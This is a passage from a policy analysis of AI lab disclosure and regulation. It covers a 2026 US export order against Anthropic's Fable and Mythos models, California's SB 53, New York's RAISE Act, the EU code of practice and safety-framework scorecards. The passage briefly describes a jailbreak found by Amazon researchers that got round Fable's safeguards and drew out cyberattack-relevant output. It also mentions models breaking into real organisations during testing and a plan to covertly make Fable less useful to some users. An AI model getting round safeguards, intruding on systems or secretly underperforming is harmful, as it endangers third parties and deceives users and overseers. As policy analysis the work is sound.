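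People also have to believe in the safeguards. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites research suggesting that society benefits from self-regulation only when companies' efforts are genuine. Publishing test results helps at least somewhat, because it gives outsiders something to check.

A lab that promotes itself as safer than its rivals makes regulation harder to head off with voluntary action. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary action was most effective at heading off regulation when the whole industry joined in, but a lab can stand out as careful only if its rivals look less careful. Each time Anthropic contrasts itself with OpenAI, it gives politicians a reason to think that voluntary action won't be enough across the industry. A lab that mainly wanted to prevent regulation would do better to praise its rivals' safety work and announce joint commitments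 with them.

The theory also assumes that government action is slow and difficult. Legislation usually is, but a minister with existing powers can act in an afternoon. If a restriction is worth 50 to officials and the effort of imposing it offsets only 2 of that, the lab would have to take voluntary measures worth more than 48 to them to stop them.

### The response to Mythos

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was withholding Mythos from the public, officials responded mainly with meetings and tests. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the heads of banks, and Britain's AISI ran its hacking tests on the model.

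More testing followed before the launch of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, on 9 June. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That claim comes from Anthropic's side, and officials may have meant something weaker by approval.

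The events of the spring support the idea that a lab gains access to officials by publicising a danger. They are also consistent with the idea that a lab can hold off government restrictions by restricting its model first. While Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, a government ban on public access would have added little, and the government did not impose one. But nobody outside the government knows whether officials considered a ban in April, so Anthropic's restraint may not have prevented one.

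### The order of 12 June

The calm after Fable's launch lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers said it let users obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call he had scheduled about something else. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that other technology executives also warned the administration.

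The two sides gave different accounts of what happened on Friday. An official told reporters that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

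The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic requiring it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

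The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two powers that Lutnick relied on. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An existing regulation lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models over the internet and the regulations don't control remote access.

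The department acted quickly, which fits the example in which officials can act with almost no effort. In July S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The department only had to send a letter, so Anthropic's safeguards could not stop it, though they might have been enough to discourage a long campaign for a law.

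### Whether Anthropic's warnings caused the order

None of the official explanations shows that Anthropic's statements about danger prompted the restrictions. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models but did not explain why controls were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials were worried about the jailbreak, but they had given it only verbal evidence of one.

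Members of Congress wanted to know more about the order, and told Lutnick in a letter of 18 June that it raised important questions for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A news report that Liccardo's office published alongside its campaign for answers noted that the government had still not given an official explanation. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he referred to the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That wording again does not show where the department's view of the danger came from.

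The timing suggests that the jailbreak was the immediate cause. Anthropic had warned about Mythos for two months, and the Commerce Department had not restricted it. The department acted one day after Jassy's call, and only after Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the refusal had led the administration to issue the order reluctantly, and he denied any connection with the earlier Pentagon dispute. Sacks had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic, so his denial isn't conclusive, but his account of the refusal matches what other officials told reporters.

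Anthropic's warnings probably still contributed to the government's action. The company had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without safeguards. Amazon then reported that users could get round the safeguards. An official who believed both statements would conclude that the public now had access to a dangerous model.

Anthropic's defence makes this explanation more plausible. The company said that the jailbreak essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same kind of work. If that is right, officials worried only about the demonstration should have been worried about GPT-5.5 too. They must have singled out Anthropic for another reason, such as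 their beliefs about the full abilities of its models or their poor relations with the company.

But officials could have formed those beliefs without Anthropic's publicity. AISI had published its test results, and the US government had itself helped to test Fable. A lab that kept quiet in public but let governments test its models would have given them much the same information. Amazon's finding would still have alarmed them, though the White House might have found it harder to justify an unprecedented order against a model that nobody had publicly called dangerous.

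The Decoder argues that the government used the order to assert its control over AI and restrict other countries' access to it, as well as responding to Anthropic's marketing. The terms of the order support this reading. A recall alone would have dealt with the jailbreak, but Lutnick restricted access by nationality and included Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the general public.

The June order is therefore good evidence that a safety failure can provoke a government, and moderate evidence that earlier warnings make the reaction harsher. It also shows that a safeguard does little to hold off government action once someone has publicly got round it. When Anthropic released Fable, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, but disclosing in advance the kind of weakness that Amazon found didn't protect the company.

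### What Anthropic lost and gained

Fable was unavailable for about 18 days. The government first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again in late June. Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the remaining controls after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. DW reported that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

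Anthropic had now done enough for officials to drop their restrictions, much as the firms in Egorov and Harstad's paper restrain themselves to end a boycott. But calling this voluntary would be misleading, because the company accepted the conditions while two of its best products were off the market. The government got extra safeguards without having to pass a law or defend its use of the 2018 power in court.

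Customers learned that an American model could become unavailable overnight. According to the news report on the Liccardo site, the order had shaken trust around the world in the reliability of the best American AI systems. That could hurt every American lab, but Anthropic's customers had just experienced the interruption themselves. But the government had also treated Fable and Mythos as essential to national security, a more striking endorsement of their power than any advertisement. It is unclear whether the endorsement or the interruption mattered more to buyers, because the slowdown in Anthropic's growth over the following quarter had several other possible causes.

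Anthropic's reputation among specialists was some help. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift it. They may have trusted Anthropic's judgement about the jailbreak, but they may also have wanted to keep using the models or feared that officials would treat their own products the same way. Officials lifted the controls more than two weeks after the letter, following technical work with Anthropic, so the letter probably wasn't decisive.

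### Expert adviser or easy target

In its S-1 that autumn, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". It believed this had already happened. It had called the June order disproportionate at the time, and said that the same standard would halt new releases by every frontier lab. The phrase covers more than warnings about models, since those positions also include Anthropic's refusal of some military uses and its support for regulation.

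The opposite view is that a lab which talks about danger becomes the expert that officials consult. Anthropic had unusually close contact with the government in 2026. Its staff worked with officials before Fable's launch and met with them almost every day during the dispute, according to a person close to the company. A lab could use such contact to learn what officials fear and to influence their standards before its rivals know what those standards are. Sacks means this sort of influence when he accuses Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

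The events of June don't support a strong version of that charge. If Anthropic had captured the officials who oversaw it, they probably wouldn't have shut down its flagship product three days after it went on sale. Jassy got a quicker result from one call than Anthropic got from weeks of joint testing, and his access didn't depend on publicising the risks of Amazon's own models, because large companies get a hearing in Washington anyway. Anthropic may have gained more technical contact with officials, which matters when they decide how to test a model but doesn't let Anthropic block a decision to restrict one.

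That contact became closer after the dispute. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. If other labs have to make similar arrangements, Anthropic will know more than they do about what satisfies the department. It might also face stricter treatment, because the government can ask it to meet the conditions it has already accepted again. The evidence so far shows that Anthropic has this access, but not that the company has used it to gain an advantage over its rivals.

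Thompson asked in Stratechery why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic answered that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. That position is consistent, but it is hard to explain to a minister who has just heard that a model its maker called dangerous is vulnerable to attack.

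Thompson also pointed to a disclosure that may have damaged Anthropic's standing in Washington more than its warnings about hacking. In Fable's system card, Anthropic said it would secretly make the model less useful to people developing competing AI models, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After complaints, it said Fable would instead openly pass such requests to a weaker model. Thompson thought the original plan confirmed some of the worst fears of the officials who had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because it showed that the company was able and willing to alter its models secretly to suit its own policies. There is no evidence that the plan influenced the June order. But a company acting only out of strategy would have had good reason not to disclose it, since it gave critics in the government a specific example to use against Anthropic and did not make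 Fable look more capable to customers.

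## How disclosure has shaped AI legislation, and whom the rules favour

Legislation has to set duties for every developer, whereas a minister can restrict a single model by letter. When California's lawmakers tried to set such duties in 2025, the leading labs had already published safety frameworks and system cards that showed what they might look like. The law they passed mostly requires labs to do what the more open ones were already doing. Some people think careful companies set a standard for the rest, while others think the industry wrote its own rules.

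### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | What labs already did | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic from 2023, then other leading labs | Yearly review, and a penalty for breaking it |
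| Publish a report with each new frontier model | System cards, some of them late or missing | A deadline, which is the model's release |
| Report the gravest incidents | Occasional public announcements | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases |
| Assess the risks of models used inside the company | Some testing, with little published | Confidential summaries for the state |
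| Protect whistleblowers | Company policies that the company could change | A legal ban on silencing certain employees |

According to a California Legislature floor analysis, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which makes the promises in it obligations. But each lab still decides how much to promise. A lab that runs nine tests has broken its framework if it promised ten, but not if it promised five. The law therefore gives labs a reason to make fewer promises as well as to keep the ones they make.

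The fines are small for companies of this size. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about that much every 16 minutes. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million.

The same amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cover only incidents that cause harm. Claude's break-ins at three organisations in 2026 led to stolen data but no reported injuries, so Anthropic may not have had to tell California about them. Labs report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The public learned more from Anthropic's voluntary post than it would from such a summary.

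Whistleblower protection was the clearest break with existing practice. In 2024 OpenAI had to abandon exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Under SB 53, developers may not stop covered employees from disclosing information if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law. However, the amendments removed contractors from this protection, which is an important gap because outside firms run some of the riskiest tests. Anthropic and Google were working with one of these firms, Irregular, when their models broke into real organisations.

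### What lawmakers took from the labs

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and then asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 turned parts of that report into law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

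To show that the dangers had grown since the veto, the report cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of how close their models were to helping novices make biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues also found "systemic opacity in key areas" and no settled norms for transparency, and argued that disclosure should therefore be compulsory. The disclosures that labs had already made helped to show that such a requirement was practical.

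SB 53 does more to make labs publish information than to verify it. The report recommended that states use the industry's expertise but also set up ways to check safety claims independently. SB 53 omits two requirements that Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* identifies in earlier proposals: outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain models.

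### Laws that check more, or punish more

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, about a tenth of the maximums in the bill the legislature passed. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which California left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors with access to confidential material could check what a published report omits, such as exactly how a lab ran a test or whether it withheld bad results, and then publish only their conclusions.

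But audits work only if the auditor is independent. A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can drop one that is too strict. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts that stop labs shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, and a body that audits the auditors.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and that developers of certified models would get a defence against some lawsuits over harm those models caused. A lab might welcome such a law because the protection could be worth more than the cost of certification. The public would benefit only if the certifiers were strict enough to make up for the weaker threat of lawsuits.

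The European Union has the largest penalties. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of annualised revenue in early 2026 would be nearly $1 billion. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers a recognised way to meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and labs that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, assess each model and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Much of what labs send to the AI Office is confidential, so the code informs the regulator more than the public.

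### The accusation of capture

In October 2025, shortly after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears about AI, the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported. Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

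This accusation makes three claims: Anthropic's warnings create demand for rules, Anthropic helps write those rules, and the rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic. Knowing whether Clark was sincere would not prove or disprove any of them.

There is decent evidence that warnings create demand for legislation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) repeats Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance of things going really badly. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who uses the companies' own statements to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. But by late 2026 politicians could also cite events, as Congresswoman Sara Jacobs did when she proposed a federal safety law in November and referred to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Voters were also worried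 about more than the labs' warnings. The exit poll in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question did not separate AI from the data centres, which use up local electricity and water.

The labs have helped shape the rules, mostly by weakening them. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 in 2024, and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. In Europe, the experts who drafted the code held separate workshops with model developers, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged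 access.

This pattern matches what specialists in AI policy worry about. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. The experts mainly feared that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Nine mentioned information management, which includes deciding what officials get to know. Danger warnings could help a lab set the agenda and manage information even if it never asked for a rule that hurt its rivals. For example, legislators who spend a session on biological weapons have less time for copyright or jobs.

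### Whether the rules burden rivals

A fixed compliance cost hurts a small firm more than a big one. If obeying SB 53 cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.015 per cent for Anthropic at its annual revenue rate in early 2026. Without an exemption, the law would favour the largest labs, as Sacks implied.

But SB 53 exempts companies that earn less than $500 million from its heaviest duties, as Amodei pointed out in his reply to Sacks. Few start-ups would reach the law's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations either. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model uses far less computing than that. The firms with most reason to complain are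 the few that have just passed both thresholds and are trying to catch up with the leaders.

Among the big labs, a law like SB 53 costs least for those that already disclosed voluntarily, because only labs that didn't have to start paying for disclosure. Anthropic could gain in this way without harming any start-ups. But once every lab has to publish a framework, Anthropic can no longer show that it is unusually careful by having one. On balance, the law probably helps Anthropic slightly against rivals that disclosed less. This commercial benefit is much smaller than Sacks alleged, since Google and Meta can easily afford to comply.

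Concern for start-ups also fails to explain the White House's next move, which a fear of fifty different sets of state rules explains better. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill, HB 286, and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), HB 286 used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and put its heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million. An administration that wanted only to protect small companies would have had little to object to in the bill, apart from its separate child-safety rules for chatbots.

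### How the labs have lined up

The leading AI companies have disagreed in public since 2024 about which rules they want. If the industry were using fear to win rules that suited it, they would presumably ask for similar ones. In the table, a dash means a company's own position is unclear.

| Lab | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (signed 2025) | Federal law overriding state AI laws |
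|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits probably exceeded costs | Supported | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Opposed a ten-year freeze in 2025; proposed overriding some laws in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Welcomed the final version | In favour |
| Google | Opposed | – | – | In favour |
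| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed | – | In favour |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | – | – | Sued to block Colorado's AI law |

Anthropic has the record most favourable to regulation, but it was lukewarm about the only bill in the table that would have seriously constrained it. It fully supported SB 53, which mostly required things the company already did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

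AI companies have also funded political campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

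Those early sums favoured the opponents of regulation by at least five to one. Anthropic's donation is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, because the company could not get the money back if its candidates lost. But it was only about 0.06 per cent of annual revenue at the company's early-2026 rate, and a firm that expected to gain from stricter rules might also spend that much. The spending mainly shows that the labs have no common plan. The one thing most of them want is a single national standard, and Anthropic's position on that has become harder to defend.

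### Anthropic's own bill

The industry has tried several ways to get federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports CCIA's argument that differing state rules are particularly expensive for smaller businesses. This argument is stronger against laws that cover every firm using AI than against laws that cover only a handful of huge developers.

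In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and was privately showing to lawmakers. It would require large developers to test their models, publish the findings, report incidents and submit to outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill borrows language from California's laws. It would write into federal law practices that began as company policy and then became state law.

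According to Baker Botts, the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department, which had taken Fable off the market with a letter four months earlier, would need an order from a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

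By comparison, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that Anthropic's draft was weaker than that bill but "pretty reasonable", and that it was more than other frontier labs had done, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

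Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, was much harsher about Anthropic's draft bill. The draft would override SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, and would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, who would certify themselves, so Bullock expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A judge deciding whether to ban a model would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer and its users, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

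These objections came from people who want more regulation, and they make a better case for the charge of regulatory capture than Sacks did. Anthropic had warned about catastrophe for years, then proposed rules that would make it harder for officials to act on its warnings. Hashim thinks that Anthropic was protecting itself after its treatment by the Trump administration, which is plausible. A company can reasonably believe both that governments need the power to stop a dangerous model and that this government had abused such a power. But the draft would also have protected every other lab, including any that Anthropic considers reckless.

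Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the dispute is about whether its draft counts as strong. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on pre-emption was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. Hashim acknowledges that the draft contains good provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. A company interested only in avoiding regulation would not have needed to write those provisions, or to circulate a bill at all.

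### The White House accord and the new Congress

At the end of September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Musk for xAI, signed an accord on AI safety with Trump. According to AP, the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

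The accord resembles the offers industries make to head off legislation. Nearly all the leading companies took part, which is the feature that proved most persuasive in experiments. It did not satisfy the industry's critics. A columnist for the Los Angeles Times described the big labs' ideas for regulation as "tantamount to self-regulation". External auditors could make the accord more than self-regulation, but only if they are independent and publish their findings, and a company that ignores them faces no legal penalty.

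The November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, and they have since moved towards stricter rules than either the accord or Anthropic's draft. On 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) set out a planned SAFE AI Act, with compulsory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. One of the three representatives proposing it, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican from Utah.

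On the same day, Trahan proposed a similar change to the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the federal law sets only a minimum, the labs will still face different rules in California, New York and Illinois, and will have gained little of the uniformity most of them wanted.

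By early December none of these proposals had become law, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

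## Whether labs change their practice after disclosing risks

Publishing a risk makes people safer only if someone changes their behaviour as a result. Researchers have shown that disclosure changed companies' behaviour in a few other industries. But in those cases a law or an outside researcher determined what the public would learn, whereas AI labs mostly decide for themselves what to disclose.

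### Mines, emissions and faces

After 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. It required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to list their safety violations in those reports and to disclose any "imminent danger order" from an inspector within four business days. This information was already public, because the mine safety regulator posted its inspection results on its website, usually within a day.

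*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies that the rule covered with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the rule took effect, injuries at the covered mines were 13 per cent lower than they would have been if they had followed the change at the other mines. Safety citations per hour of inspection were 11 per cent lower on the same basis. The two groups had followed similar trends in the ten years before the rule, so the rule is the most likely cause of these differences.

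Coal mines under the rule became safer but produced less per hour worked, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. This suggests that the owners changed how they ran the mines, since changing only their paperwork would not have lowered productivity.

The pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, its shares fell by 0.41 per cent on average, and mutual funds cut their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the researchers as calling SEC forms "effectively the billboards of the financial community". The same facts had much less effect when published on a government website that few investors read.

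Carbon emissions provide a similar example. When Britain made listed companies report emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers, according to research cited by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*

Outsiders can also change companies' conduct without a law. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and publicly named three companies whose programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the programs again in *Actionable Auditing*. They found that IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had all released updates within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered,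 still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of these women, respectively.

Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores, so they might have been improving too, but the gap suggests that being named made a difference. The three companies had an unusually easy problem to fix, because the audit showed which faces their programs got wrong and anyone could rerun the test. A lab that finds its model deceiving people has a harder problem to fix, and outsiders can't easily check whether the fix worked.

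Anthropic's move to the stock market brings it closer to the position of mine owners, who must list each of their violations, but it doesn't have to list each of its models' safety failures. Companies rarely volunteer that sort of detail. Allmendinger and colleagues studied AI incidents and found that only about 1 per cent led a company to revise an existing risk warning to reflect the incident.

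### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful lab can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. Kolt and colleagues expect closer scrutiny to put pressure on labs. They also expect shared information to spread good practice, because a lab that reads about a rival's dangerous test result can adjust its own tests and safeguards.

Safety frameworks look like the best example of labs changing their practice after disclosing risks. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it. Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

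Judging by the timing, though, governments deserve much of the credit. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's original comparison, in August of that year, covered only three policies. Most of the twelve frameworks therefore came out after a public promise to governments, and some came out when the European Union and California were already preparing to require them. Anthropic's example probably influenced the content of the frameworks more than companies' decisions to publish them.

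METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul but had not published one by the end of 2025, including the French lab Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered AI that runs on its devices.

All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, which are the parts that commit a company to the least. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Eight give conditions for halting development, which could put a lab behind its competitors, and seven say the company will test a model thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating what it can do.

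### What the frameworks commit labs to

Counting frameworks is a poor way to test whether labs are in a race to the top, because a rival can copy a framework's form without its substance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*) scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Vague phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

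Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. As the researchers acknowledge, low scores are unsurprising when such a young industry is judged by a standard taken from nuclear power.

Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company got on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which would score 54 per cent. Labs that copied each other's best ideas would score close to that, but the median is a third of it. Even Anthropic would gain 20 points by adopting practices that its rivals had already put in writing.

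The gap is widest in governance, where the hypothetical framework scores 75 per cent and the median company scores 20 per cent. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit. Other industries have had risk executives and internal audit for decades, so the novelty of AI doesn't explain the gap. The labs may be reluctant to let anyone inside the company block their decisions.

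Imitation can also lower standards. Several companies measure the danger of their models relative to what competitors have already released. If one lab releases a riskier model, the others can treat the same risk as normal.

These scores measure what labs promise, and a lab may do better or worse than it promised. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share test results. The same researchers helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third, so that result deserves some caution. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to the May 2025 version of its framework. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and has since revised the new one four times.

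### What the indexes show over time

If public scrutiny improved companies' conduct, they should do better each time someone grades them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest record of such grades, scores developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of how much they publish about the making, testing and use of their main model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The rise shows that outside requests can lead companies to disclose more. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

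The fall in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. It also added companies that publish little, including xAI, which scored 14. But some companies did become less open, which suggests that any pressure the index exerted in 2024 had weakened within a year. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic.

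The five big American companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. They may rank higher because business customers demand more information, or because companies that aren't competing to build the most capable model have fewer secrets to protect.

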